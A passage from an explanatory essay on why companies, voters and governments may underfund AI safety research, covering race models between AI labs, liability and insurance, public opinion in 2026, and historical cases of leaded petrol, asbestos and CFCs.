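Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected the new commitments to cost the company much.

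Karpf is most critical of the plan to put outside evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and might hesitate to offend a future employer. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested in Anthropic.

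In his second essay, Amodei asks for evaluators to be required by law, which meets part of this objection. A law could also let a public body choose and pay them, which would deal with Karpf's point about salaries. It would not satisfy Karpf entirely, because an AI company would still have helped write the rules.

### Time that nobody uses

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, welcomes the open letter's admission that society may need to buy time. But he dismisses two of its proposed uses for that time, security measures and stronger oversight, because he thinks neither could restrain rapidly self-improving machines. In his view, the time is valuable only if people use it to avoid building such machines.

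Even if research can help, a slowdown does not ensure that anyone does it. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research loses 45 percent of the company's chips. Of those 45 percentage points, 32 go to serving customers and 7 to safety and other non-capability research. A company could obey the cap by using all the freed chips to serve customers, and a year later it might know little more about how to control its models. The August plan would prevent this with its 25 percent minimum for safety research. To use that many chips well, a company that now gives safety research a few percent would need far more good experiments, and more people to design them and check the results.

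## Why companies, voters and governments might spend too little on safety

AI companies lose money when their products fail, and politicians can lose office over disasters. Economists and psychologists have given several reasons to doubt that these incentives are strong enough to make the people who control AI budgets fund the right amount of safety research without outside pressure. However, some of the best-known experiments behind these doubts have not held up well.

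### Findings that rivals can use

Suppose a safety finding costs $1 million to produce and saves the AI industry $2 million in accidents and lawsuits. A company with 30 percent of the market gets $0.6 million of that saving. It would lose $0.4 million by paying for the research, so it declines, even though the industry as a whole would gain $1 million. Nelson and Arrow described this problem for basic research.

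The same company would pay for the finding if it cost $0.5 million. Spillovers block a project only when it costs more than one company would gain but less than everyone would gain together. A company with over half the market would pay the full $1 million, and several smaller ones might agree to split the bill. But if the finding also spared people outside the industry $10 million of harm that they could never sue over, no company would have a financial reason to consider that benefit, whatever its market share.

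Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects underspending to be worst for exploratory safety research, where the costs come first and the results are ideas that spread easily. He expects it to be milder for improvements to established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which companies have refined because it makes their products better. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question mentioned biased decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that research on catastrophic risks is the most neglected kind, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that.

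### The race between companies

Two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If both are careful, or both race, they split it equally. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that races has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys both businesses. After allowing for that risk, their average earnings in billions of dollars are:

| | B is careful | B races |
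|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| A races | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 32, B gets 32 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 32 when they could have had 50. The chance of disaster is 36 percent, and the table leaves out the harm to everyone else. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI industry.

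Greater danger can end the dilemma. Suppose each racing company had a 50 percent chance of causing the disaster. If its rival were careful, a company would earn 50 by being careful and 40 by racing. If its rival raced, it would earn 10 by being careful and 12.5 by racing. Each company would therefore do whatever it expected the other to do. If the chance were above 60 percent, both would be careful.

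Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which uses a fuller model where two companies can change speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed rate. The companies race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either can happen in between. Companies might therefore slow down without a law, but only if they recognise the danger. Trout thinks the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk.

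An early model of such a race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, has any number of teams. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, the result is:

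risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

- n is the number of teams.
- e is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival's success and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster.
- μ is the importance of skill. When μ is at least e × n, the risk is zero.

With μ at 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest. The risk is then:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
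|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity of 1, and each team knows its own skill | 67% | 83% |

When a team knows it is weak, it cuts precautions to catch up, so this knowledge increases the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people behaved similarly in a laboratory game. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

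In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it harder to hold back when they can hide their latest systems, because one can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy because their model lets each team choose its precautions only once, so no team can respond to a rival that cheats. Real companies can respond, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's answer.

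Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Giving each company more resources makes AI safer when there are few companies but more dangerous when there are many, so a subsidy could have either effect.

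A company that can convince others it will go slowly may persuade them to slow down too, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the 18-month scenario to three companies and finds that rivals slow only part of the way. Gan then compares rules that bind all three:

| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No common rule | 75% |
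| Every company gives safety research 25 percent of its chips | 53.6% |
| Every company limits capability research to the share that is best for them jointly | 4.1% |

The limit on capability research would lengthen the 18 months to 69 months. In this model, a race is harmful mostly because it leaves safety researchers too little time, and larger safety budgets make up for only part of that. But the 4.1 percent figure depends on the original scenario's assumption about how much safety research achieves, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies race as fast as they did in that scenario.

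Competition can also make companies wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that the advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but that a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. The motive to wait is stronger for, say, a hospital software firm choosing when to adopt AI than for a developer that believes the first to reach AGI will win everything.

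### Why companies invest anyway

Customers don't want a model that invents facts or deletes their files, so a company that prevents such accidents gains an advantage over its rivals. Trout expects competition to produce a lot of this work. Competition gives companies less reason to work on preventing a rare catastrophe, because customers can't see which company has made it less likely, and a start-up that needs to increase its revenue this year may not be able to wait for the benefit.

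*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary accidents in a market where one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider can collect data to make the model safer for every agency, and each agency can collect more to make its own chatbot safer.

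The agencies invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot also lets an agency take business from its rivals. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles. Tsoy's formulas then give these amounts of data, with the best level for industry profit set at 100:

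| | Safety data |
|---|---|
| Best for industry profit | 100 |
| What the agencies choose | 153 |
| Best for the industry and its customers together | 158 |

The agencies spend 50% more than the industry would like, but still slightly less than would be best for everyone in the market. If there were ten agencies instead of five, they would spend more than that level. The level doesn't account for the harm that accidents do directly to customers.

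The provider may invest too little in safety. Extra training that costs it $1 million might save five agencies $300,000 each, or $1.5 million in all. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but if it can bargain for only half the gain, it gets $750,000 and so doesn't do the training. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but they negotiate separately. Tsoy finds that fines and minimum safety standards would increase investment but lower profits and perhaps slow adoption. A subsidy to the provider could also increase investment.

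Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It applies to errors that happen often enough for companies to measure them and that become steadily rarer with more training data. It is good evidence against the claim that companies neglect all safety research, but it can't show whether they do enough to prevent an AI system from escaping their control.

### Lawsuits and insurance

People harmed by somebody else's AI can't protect themselves by switching products, so the threat of lawsuits matters more for them than competition does. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, while the company's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion.

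In 2025 Trout thought a bill for $20 billion could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though not Google or Microsoft. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, so the largest start-ups could probably pay such a bill now. Even in 2025, Trout doubted that the threat of such a bill mattered much, because executives who think the race will decide humanity's future would hardly act differently if they had to keep $20 billion in reserve. Legal liability also can't be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

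Insurance could make safety research more profitable. If one insurer covered every AI company's losses, it would save the full $2 million from the safety finding described earlier, so it would be willing to pay $1 million for it. Trout gives the example of American car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and tests how well cars protect people in crashes. The three largest insurers have 80 percent of the market, so they could cooperate more easily than millions of drivers, and they had more to gain from the results than any single carmaker.

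Trout doesn't expect this to happen in AI unless governments require companies to insure against catastrophes, because insurers usually exclude such risks from ordinary policies and overconfident founders buy too little cover. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers). Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't pay for the study, but the paper also describes how insurance can fail. Insured companies may take less care, and some insurers have reduced claims by helping clients hide damaging information. Insurers would also have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that their customers don't use.

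An industry's shared reputation is another reason for companies to invest in safety, but they may not act on it until something goes wrong. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They created an institute to inspect plants and a mutual insurer that uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Before the accident, operators had carried insurance, and a 1975 law had made them share the cost of very large accidents, yet they had not policed one another effectively.

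### What voters notice

Voters could make governments fund the research that companies neglect, but people's concern often doesn't grow in proportion to the harm. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 when 2,000 birds were at risk, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If voters judge human lives the same way, a risk to a billion people may get hardly more money than a risk to a million.

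Critics pointed out that the survey had also described all three numbers as about 2 percent of the bird population or less, which made the similar answers less surprising. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys of this kind and found that people usually offered to pay more for a larger benefit. Their offers rise less than proportionally with the size of the benefit, but they are rarely as insensitive to it as the bird study suggests.

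Psychologists often cite a 2007 experiment to explain why large disasters leave people unmoved, but its result did not replicate in 2023. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in the original study that people gave $2.38 on average after reading about one hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference.

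In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter thought the difference between losing 80 percent and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing no one and losing 80 percent. About three-quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. Studies published in 2023 by Matthew Coleman and colleagues found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. Americans typically put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be around 30 percent for prevention to become the top priority. People can therefore want more spending than governments provide and still vote based on other issues.

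Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". Governments usually improve their rules after accidents. After a plane crash, for example, they find the faulty part and order airlines to replace it. They can't do this for a disaster that has never happened, and a severe enough one would leave nobody to learn from it.

Experiments support the claim that people discount dangers they haven't experienced. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let people choose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. About two-thirds of those who read the odds chose the certain loss. Fewer than a third did so when they had to learn the odds by trying each option, often because they stopped before seeing the large loss. Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2018 and found the same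 difference, although its size varied. Flood insurance purchases fit the pattern too. The economist Justin Gallagher found that they rose by about 9 percent in American communities after a flood, then fell back to their old level over roughly nine years.

This finding is more reliable than the one about the hungry girl, but it also shows that a clear description of the odds can make people cautious. Nobody can give voters a clear description of the odds for AI because experts disagree so widely about the risk.

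### What officials gain

In a 2009 study of American presidential elections and federal disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported that voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who funds AI safety research may likewise get no credit for preventing a catastrophe. The study covered local disasters, though, and voters might treat a national programme differently.

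Short terms of office also weaken officials' incentive to spend on safety if the danger is distant. If a catastrophe is equally likely in each of the next 20 years, four-fifths of the danger comes after a president's four-year term. But Amodei fears serious damage from AI agents within 6 to 12 months. An official who believes him has a selfish reason to act now, so this argument is weaker for AI than for slower problems such as climate change.

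Much of the benefit also goes to foreigners. Suppose a $1 billion research programme lowers the chance that everyone on Earth dies by 1 in 100,000. It would save about 82,000 lives on average, including 3,400 Americans and 60 Danes. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth $34 billion to Americans, so the US government should pay for it even if it cares about nobody else. It is worth only $600 million to Danes, so a Danish government that reasoned the same way would leave it to others. The incentive to wait for someone else is strongest in small countries, and it can't by itself explain a small American budget. Future generations might benefit most, but they can't vote.

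### The attention of 2026

Americans paid much more attention to AI's dangers in 2026. Axios traces the change to a series of disclosures by AI companies. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause its training. He had heard warnings about AI for years, so his reaction fits the idea that experience persuades people more than predictions do. Nobody died in the break-in, so his reaction also shows that the experience doesn't have to be a catastrophe.

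The polls agree on the general mood:

- 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
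- 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used different questions, because answers can depend on the wording. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. These results don't show how much tax people would pay for safety research, or whether they would choose it over better hospitals.

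Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American candidates in this election cycle. That is more than Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for technical safety research. The donors included AI researchers, and some donors gave because they feared that the AI industry's political spending would silence candidates. Elections can change what governments fund, but this money did not pay for research directly.

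The government also acted, though more through rules than research grants. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, and predicts that it won't slow the race. The audits may lead companies to do more safety work. But Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Mills, that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will have to outpace competitors to earn that money back.

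There is much less sign that research money followed. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research was large for the field, but before the summer's events the British government had already built up its Alignment Project and the OpenAI Foundation had already announced its $1 billion of spending. The money the White House pledged in July was for scientists who use AI, and Congress hasn't settled NSF's budget. Companies' spending is harder to judge. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers a week that ended on July 20, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, so a second measurement would show whether the alarm changed how the company uses its chips.

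Safety spending may be low because budgets have not had time to respond to public worry about AI. Governments plan budgets a year or more ahead, and universities need time to hire people. If the worry fades as slowly as demand for flood insurance does after a flood, it could still influence several budgets, even if nothing else goes wrong. The public may also want something other than research. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, and a politician can respond with a law that costs taxpayers very little.

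## Technologies whose harms were studied too late

Public alarm about a product can fade before anyone funds the research it seems to call for. In 1924 the main additive in leaded petrol killed some of the workers who made it. The deaths made headlines, and experts appointed by the US government asked for long-term studies of the danger to the public. The government funded hardly any until 1970.

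The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection published in 2001 and 2013, covers leaded petrol, asbestos and many other hazards. Its editors asked when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it and what resulted from the delay. They mostly picked warnings that proved right, and some contributors had taken part in the disputes. The lead industry had attacked the research of Herbert Needleman, who wrote the chapter on lead with David Gee. Gee had visited asbestos factories as a trade union's safety adviser.

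### Leaded petrol and the deaths of 1924

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Alcohol also worked. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) includes the historian Bill Kovarik's account of how Midgley drove from Dayton to Indianapolis that year on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol. Midgley told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". But alcohol was expensive to make, and GM expected to earn much less from it than from tetraethyl lead. In 1924 GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to produce the lead additive. They kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

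Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, asked GM whether it had considered the danger of leaded gasoline to the public. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and predicted that streets would contain too little lead to detect. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the lead additive on animals, under an agreement that let the Ethyl Corporation approve the reports before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the work because GM was paying for it.

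In late October 1924, a worker at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, began to hallucinate, and he died within days. Four of his colleagues soon died, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. The day after the fifth death at the New Jersey plant, the Bureau of Mines published a report on its animal tests of the additive, which concluded that the public was safe. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

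New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 20, 1925. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had said in a speech the month before that this was probably "the greatest single question in the field of public health" that Americans had ever faced. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

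Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. Few people knew he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a government scientist who wanted lead kept away from the public, but added that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". The conference ended in less than seven hours and hardly discussed alternatives, though the Surgeon General had planned to spend days on them.

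Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months, the committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. But a study this small and short could detect only harm that was common and appeared quickly. If leaded petrol had given a chronic disease to 1 person in 1,000 each year, a group of 252 would most likely have had no cases in seven months, while the United States would have had more than 100,000 a year. The committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and wanted Congress to pay for studies that followed people for years, but the Public Health Service never carried them out.

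### Forty years of company research

Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave $130,000, a couple of million dollars in today's money, to start a laboratory in Cincinnati. They chose Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who had spoken for the industry at the conference, to run it. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM conducted and paid for every study of the additive over the next 40 years.

Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. His critics replied that both groups had breathed in lead at work. Suppose someone with no exposure carries 1 unit of lead, an office worker at the plant carries 8 and a man who handles the additive carries 10. Comparing the two employees suggests that handling the additive raises lead by a quarter, but the man who handles it has ten times the natural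 amount.

Kehoe accepted the criticism and looked for a cleaner comparison in a farming village outside Mexico City. But the villagers had lead in their food and utensils, so he made the same mistake again. He may well have believed his results, but nobody else had the money to check them, and other authorities relied on them. In 1930 a British government committee took advice from Kehoe and approved leaded petrol. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop saying its product was dangerous.

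### How lead came out of petrol

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. To work out the age of the Earth from lead in rocks, he had to keep stray lead out of his samples. He wondered where so much of it came from, and studied ancient ice from Greenland and fish from deep in the Pacific. In 1965 he reported that Americans were exposed to about 100 times the natural level of lead. He argued that the amounts Kehoe had called normal were typical but not natural.

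The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. Kehoe called it "remarkably naïve" and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Representatives of Ethyl visited Patterson and, he said, tried to buy him with research money. The Public Health Service then did not renew his contract, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another. These decisions don't prove that Ethyl was behind either one, but they show that a critic of the industry had few funders to turn to.

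If anything, Patterson had been cautious. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the preindustrial level of lead in human blood at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. The average American child had 13.7 in 1976, more than 800 times as much. In the 1960s, US health authorities had considered a child's level elevated only at 60 or above.

Patterson had shown that people carried a lot of lead, but not that it was hurting them. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that low levels of lead reduced intelligence. That year Needleman and his colleagues published a publicly funded study of the lead in more than 2,000 children's milk teeth. Children with higher levels had IQs about 5 points lower on average. The industry called this difference small. But if the average IQ of a million children falls from 100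 to 95, and the usual spread of scores stays the same, the number below 70 rises from about 23,000 to 48,000 and the number above 130 falls from about 23,000 to 10,000.

By then, lead was already being phased out of American petrol for another reason. In 1970 GM announced that it would fit catalytic converters to its cars to meet the new Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. New cars would need unleaded fuel whether or not lead harmed children. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting that rule and stress how much it depended on independent research. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule and said the law allowed regulators to act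 before harm occurred.

Companies also controlled much of the information about costs. A newspaper advertisement in 1973 said that removing lead from petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Germany limited lead in petrol in 1972 and tightened the limit in 1976, and the cost to its economy seems to have been insignificant.

From 1976 to 1980, American refiners halved their use of lead in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured lead in old and new hair from people in Utah. The average was about 50 parts per million in the 1970s and 0.5 after 2020. Petrol doesn't explain the whole decline, because the area's lead smelters had also closed. The United States finished its phase-out in the mid-1990s, and *Relation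 of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that every country has now removed lead from petrol for cars.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead levels as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person in the country. Nearly all of these people were born after the 1925 conference, so a ban then would have prevented most of the damage from petrol. Lead exposure may also affect memory later in life. Brown, Lombard and colleagues (2025), in *Historical Atmospheric Lead Concentrations (1960‐1974) and Memory Problems Half a Century Later*, found more memory problems among older Americans in places where the air had once contained more lead. Their study relies on self-reported memory problems and can't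 show that lead was the cause.

### Asbestos

Warnings about asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, started earlier and came from people whose job was to look for danger. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. She also explained that the presence of healthy old workers did not show the dust was safe, because those who had fallen ill or died were no longer there to count, and that reliable death statistics would settle the matter.

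Nobody collected the early reports of deaths among asbestos workers. Montague Murray, a London doctor, treated an asbestos worker who said that all nine of the people he had started with were dead, mostly at about 30. Murray told a government inquiry about this in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now controlling their dust. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that the inquiry didn't check the man's story and left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

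The British government finally paid for a proper study of asbestos workers in the late 1920s. Investigators examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out workers who had quit through illness. The study led to the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931. But the rules applied only to some factory processes and didn't protect the builders and insulation workers who handled the finished products. The authorities prosecuted only two companies or individuals under them in 37 years.

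Research on asbestos and cancer depended more on the manufacturers. Three internal investigations at the British company Turner Brothers found no extra lung cancer, though the company doctor admitted he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked an outside expert, Richard Doll, to look at the deaths. Doll found that people with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955.

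In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on mine waste. In New York, a manufacturer refused to let Irving Selikoff see its records, so he used a trade union's instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with long exposure. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

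One reason for the delay was the time these diseases take to appear, about 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and 40 for mesothelioma. If a factory halved its dust in 1935, doctors couldn't measure the remaining cancer risk until about 1960. If the factory had halved its dust again by then, its managers could say that the new figures described conditions that no longer existed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". For most of the century, it let people treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

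The economist John Kay thinks the asbestos tragedy "was not, fundamentally, anyone's fault" and calls it a cruel trick of nature. That is partly true of mesothelioma, which can result from a few months' exposure and had not been clearly linked to asbestos before 1960. But it is hard to accept for asbestosis after 1930, when the government knew how common the disease was and had rules it didn't enforce.

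Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 forecast that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace had an interest in a high figure, and the estimate doesn't count lives that asbestos saved by preventing fires. But many American oil refineries already used mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, so a ban need not have left buildings unprotected.

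### Chlorofluorocarbons

In the 1930s Midgley, the chemist who had introduced leaded petrol, led the GM team that turned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into commercial products. Earlier cooling fluids could explode or poison people if they leaked. CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic and hardly react with anything, so they made refrigerators much safer. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam, and production of the two main kinds grew from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

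No inspector or doctor had reported any harm from CFCs. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) describes how the British scientist James Lovelock built a detector sensitive enough to find traces of them in the air. A funding panel rejected his proposal to measure them across the Atlantic because it thought this was impossible. He went anyway in 1971 and found them all the way to Antarctica, but his interest was in how air moves around the planet. In 1973 he concluded that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard" (quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*).

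Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to chlorofluorocarbons in the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission had long paid for his work on radioactivity. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that the commission let him add the question to his grant if he moved some money from his other projects. Neither he nor Mario Molina, a young researcher who chose the topic, had much experience studying the atmosphere. They finished in four months, mostly by combining measurements that other scientists had already published.

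They found that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so the molecules last for decades and slowly drift upwards. Most of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, lies between 15 and 50 kilometres up. At about 25 to 30 kilometres, there is enough ultraviolet light to break the CFCs apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

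ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), which then combines with a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules.

In 1974, Molina and Rowland published their prediction that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. CFC manufacturers set up a committee that disputed every step of the argument and blamed volcanoes for chlorine in the stratosphere. But the companies didn't control the evidence, and two committees of the National Academy of Sciences largely supported the prediction. In December 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, though nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Japan and several European countries with new CFC factories resisted stronger international rules.

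In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station fell steeply every spring. October readings had dropped from 300 to 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984, a larger loss than the original theory had predicted. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, shows that NASA researchers had mapped the hole in 1984 but hadn't yet presented the result, which corrects Schummer's suggestion that NASA mistook its low satellite readings for errors. The British data went back to the 1950s because the station had routinely measured ozone for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

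In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to restrict CFCs. It has ended almost 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had found a way out "by good fortune rather than good judgement". CFCs already in the air will keep damaging the ozone layer for decades, and there would be far fewer of them if someone had asked in 1950, as Rowland later did, what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere.

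### Whether more research money would have helped

| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale production begins | 1923 | 1879 | 1930s |
| First warning on record | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 |
| Who paid for early research on harm | The makers | The makers and the British government | The US government |
| First lasting national limit | 1972 (Germany) | 1931 (Britain) | 1978 (United States) |
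| Full phase-out, ban or treaty | 1995 (United States) | 1999 (Britain) | 1987 (treaty) |
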